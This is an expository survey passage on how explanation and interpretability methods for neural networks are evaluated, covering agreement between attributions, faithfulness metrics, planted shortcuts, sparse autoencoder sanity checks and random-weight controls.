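Neely and colleagues trace the use of agreement as a test to a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, *Attention Is Not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of a text by their attention weights in a model, then compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one based on removing each word in turn. The correlations were weak, which they took as evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. Other researchers then modified attention so that it agreed better with such methods, and presented the closer agreement as a gain in faithfulness.

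Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected to this approach and suggested a more direct check: replace the attention weights with equal ones and see whether accuracy falls. Neely and colleagues ran this check on a task that involves pairs of sentences. Equal weights lowered the accuracy of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, from 66.7% to 65.9%, and that of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, from 77.9% to 59.9%. The BiLSTM's accuracy on this task barely depended on its attention weights, so those weights couldn't have explained much, regardless of what they correlated with.

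The main experiment compared attention with five other methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between pairs of these five methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Without ties, a τ of 0.11 means two rankings order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

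If low agreement disqualified a method, it would also disqualify the methods that Jain and Wallace's followers used as a standard. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement isn't a suitable test unless the true ranking is known. They add that a ranking of words captures only part of a model's behaviour, so different rankings may be equally faithful.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that similar explanations don't always have correlated rankings. Suppose two methods pick the same three words in the same order from a 20-word sentence, then rank the other 17 at random. Of the 190 word pairs, 54 include a top word and so have the same order in both rankings, while the other 136 agree only by chance. The expected τ is 54 ÷ 190 = 0.28. In a 200-word review, it would be 0.03. The values for DistilBERT could therefore be low even if the methods agree on the few words that matter, especially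 in the longer texts.

### Making explanations agree

Krishna and colleagues called the frequent conflict between explanations the disagreement problem. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues tried to reduce it by training the model for both accuracy and correlation between two explanations of its output, the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

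On a dataset of Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, played no part in training. Their agreement rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%. Raising agreement made the networks somewhat less accurate, though they stayed more accurate than a linear model.

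Schwarzschild and colleagues state that more agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. They chose the two gradient methods partly because matching them should make the network more nearly linear. Gradient methods differ less on such a network. If the network did become more linear, the explanations may describe it better, but that is no evidence that they described the original network well.

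### Explanations optimised for their own test

Many researchers compare explanations with the model's behaviour instead of with each other. Two common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls without the words an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those words. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are considered better.

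*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) points out that one can search directly for the explanation that scores best on an evaluation metric. The paper's method, E*, tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats the last two steps until it has ranked the whole sentence. On film reviews averaging 19 words, E* scored 0.720 for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method.

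For a sentence of average length, 19 words, one could find the exact best ranking by running the model once on each of the 524,288 subsets of words and combining the results. Subsets are enough because each term of the score depends only on which words make up the top group. They describe an exhaustive search as impossible at that length because they count orderings, of which there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Finding the exact best ranking would show how close E* comes to the optimum.

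The table compares E* with the usual methods. Occlusion ranks each word by the effect of removing it alone, and SHAP averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words. The last three columns come from models retrained on altered reviews, where a planted word, a planted sentence or a set of replaced words determined the label. Each of these columns gives the share of those words that a method ranked at the top.

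| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Rank correlation with single-word removal | Planted word | Planted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E* | 0.720 | 0.438 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.527 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.369 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
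| Gradient length | 0.218 | 0.162 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Occlusion scores a perfect 1.000 in the second column because the test and the method measure the same thing. Zhou and Shah call this definition-evaluation duality, meaning that any measure of quality defines an explanation method that does best on it, and any explanation method can serve as the standard for the others. A perfect score may therefore show only that the method and the test share a definition.

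The test with replaced words shows that this score guarantees little. Occlusion measures the exact effect of removing a word, but it found only 40% of the words that carried the label. In that test, "a" marked one label and "the" marked the other, so the label depended on which of the two appeared, and deleting one doesn't turn it into the other. The 40% may somewhat understate occlusion's performance, because the reviews contained several such clues and the model didn't need them all.

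Gradient length, by contrast, came last of the real methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency but did about as well as LIME on planted sentences.

### Rival criteria of faithfulness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can even rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 that a review is positive, adds 0.3 if the review contains "superb", "great" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "charming". A review with all three words gets 0.9. One explanation of that score names "superb" and another names "charming".

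Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favor different words here, though both are measured correctly. Keeping only "superb" gives an output of 0.8 and keeping only "charming" gives 0.6, so "superb" is better by sufficiency. Removing "superb" changes nothing because "great" is still there, but removing "charming" lowers the output to 0.8, so "charming" is better by comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders in at least one case. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the comparisons into one score.

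Criteria for faithfulness could conflict because people have different concepts of it, define a shared concept precisely in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second possibility. All eight criteria test a claim against the model's output, but the same explanation can be read as making different claims. A highlighted word could mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the output. If they are right, the choice between criteria should depend on how people will use the explanation.

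Their example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. These notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, so the stated reasons must be the real grounds for the decision. They are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short, which may require a different claim about the same model.

This argument is convincing for highlighted words and importance scores, the only explanations it covers. It excludes tests that change the model itself, so it doesn't establish what would make an explanation of a latent or an attention head faithful.

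Agreement between measures of faithfulness has the same weakness as agreement between explanation methods. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, found that five faithfulness measures correlated strongly with each other, while two others did not correlate with the rest. A majority vote would favor the five, but they may be variations on one test, and the correlations can't show whether the other two are bad measures or good measures of something else.

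### What disagreement shows

When two methods are meant to produce the same ranking, their disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than their agreement. Suppose they order 45% of word pairs differently, as the methods did on average on DistilBERT. Each of those pairs must be in the wrong order in one of the two rankings, so at least one method gets 22% or more of all pairs wrong. Agreement doesn't limit how wrong the methods can be, because two identical rankings can both be entirely wrong.

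But different methods often measure different things. In the "superb" and "great" example, occlusion correctly gives each word a score of zero, because removing either one alone has no effect. A method that removes both together correctly finds a large effect. Averaging the two scores would produce a number that measures neither effect.

It therefore makes sense to state what each method is supposed to measure before comparing results. If the methods are supposed to measure the same quantity but their results disagree, an exact measurement on a few examples can show which method is wrong. If the quantities differ, the disagreement may be a useful finding, such as evidence that two words are redundant.

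Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to judge film reviews and score the importance of each word, sometimes before giving its judgement and sometimes after. The scores were quite different from those of occlusion and LIME but did about as well on several faithfulness measures, so the disagreement was hard to interpret.

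The explanations could be equally faithful to different aspects of the model. Huang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that ChatGPT's predictions weren't fine-grained enough for the measures to work properly. If removing almost any single word leaves the stated confidence at 0.8, very different word rankings get the same score, so similar scores don't show that the explanations are equally good.

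### Planted shortcuts

A better test uses a model whose reasons the researcher already knows. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to build one from an ordinary dataset of labelled texts:

1. Choose a rule that links new tokens to the label, such as one token for positive and another for negative.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens and set the labels by the rule. These copies make the dataset 20% larger.
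3. Train one model on the original data and another on the extended data.
4. Test both on new texts where only the rule determines the label.
5. Count how many of the inserted tokens each explanation method puts at the top of its ranking.

The rules were of three kinds. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token affected the label only if another special token was present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. For the two-token rules, one of the tokens was also added to some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a model couldn't rely on one token alone.

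The fourth step checks that the model uses the rule by testing it on new texts in which nothing else could indicate the answer. The BERT models trained on the extended data got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance.

The table gives the lowest and highest share of inserted tokens that each method found over nine combinations of rule and dataset.

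| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero had identical scores in all nine settings, and on average they found only 44% of the tokens. Someone who tested explanations by agreement would probably have trusted this pair and treated gradient length, which found nearly all the tokens, as the outlier. The match may come from BERT's early normalisation step, which removes most differences in embedding size. Moving an embedding towards zero would then change little after that step, and averaging gradients along the way would add nothing.

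A result on one kind of network or rule may not hold for another. Gradient length was the best choice for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in six of the nine LSTM settings. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every token under the single-token rule but only 35% under one of the two-token rules.

Zhou and Shah note that an explanation method can optimise for comprehensiveness but not for a planted truth, because the researcher withholds the answer. But researchers can plant only mechanisms they can think of. Finding an inserted token is good evidence that a method can find similar shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it can explain how a model recognises sarcasm.

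### Planted features and random latents

The same idea can test whether a sparse autoencoder finds the right units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and level of activity.

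When all directions were equally common, three of the four methods reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth method, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

Real features vary greatly in how common they are. When the artificial features also varied this way, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of them and the other three autoencoders recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong units. If real language models resemble the artificial data, many methods could agree on what activates a latent that matches nothing in the model.

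Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less. One version kept the latents' output directions fixed at random values, and another fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active. A third trained the output directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text.

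| Measure | Restricted versions | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps show that a good score on the usual measures isn't enough to establish that training has found meaningful latents, but they don't show that the trained latents are meaningless. The version with limited movement also still allows considerable learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The versions with fully fixed weights are stricter tests.

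The measures also vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much the measures in a widely used test suite vary randomly between runs, whether they correlate with known answers on artificial data, and whether they can distinguish different stages of training. Two measures, one testing the removal of particular concepts and the other the removal of spurious correlations, failed more than one of these checks.

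### Networks with random weights

Another check is to apply the explanation method to a network that hasn't learned anything. If the method scores equally well on trained and random networks, the scores aren't evidence of learned mechanisms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of similar size.

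A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent from its activating texts, then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other texts activate the latent. On the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token it read, even when a token repeated. The descriptions then did little better than chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

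A random network can still have accurate explanations, because each word enters as the same list of numbers every time and random layers can preserve that information. If a latent is active only on "Paris", the description "the word Paris" correctly states when it is active, whether the network is trained or random. The description would mislead only if someone took it as evidence of something the model had learned.

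Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract patterns. In the random networks, it stayed lower, and latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures a layer's computation by how strongly each latent after the layer depends on each latent before it. Far fewer of these dependencies were large in trained networks than in networks with random weights. But the paper's scores for automatic descriptions were very similar for two kinds of autoencoder that differ in how many of these dependencies are large.

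### Predictions on new inputs

An explanation should also make correct predictions on new inputs, ones not used to write it, but some predictions are much easier to get right by luck than others. Suppose an explanation has a 0.5 probability of being true, and that a true explanation predicts correctly on 90% of new inputs and a false one on 50%. If the explanation is right on nine out of ten independent inputs, the probability that it is true rises to 0.98. If a false explanation would be right on 85% of inputs, the same result raises the probability only to 0.53.

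Two descriptions of a neuron can easily make the same predictions on new sentences from the original corpus, so it is better to test them on an input where their predictions differ. For the food and music neuron, the description "this neuron counts food words" predicts a value of 0 for a sentence with three music words and no food words. The true value is 10, so this one sentence is enough to reject the description, whereas a thousand new recipes would all have supported it.

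Descriptions of random networks often passed the activation test, so passing it doesn't show that a model has learned to use the latent. A researcher could also test the latent's effect on outputs by writing down which words should become more likely when its activation increases, and then increasing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such interventions can work in one setting and fail in another, so some of the predictions should concern kinds of text that weren't used to find the latent or write its description.
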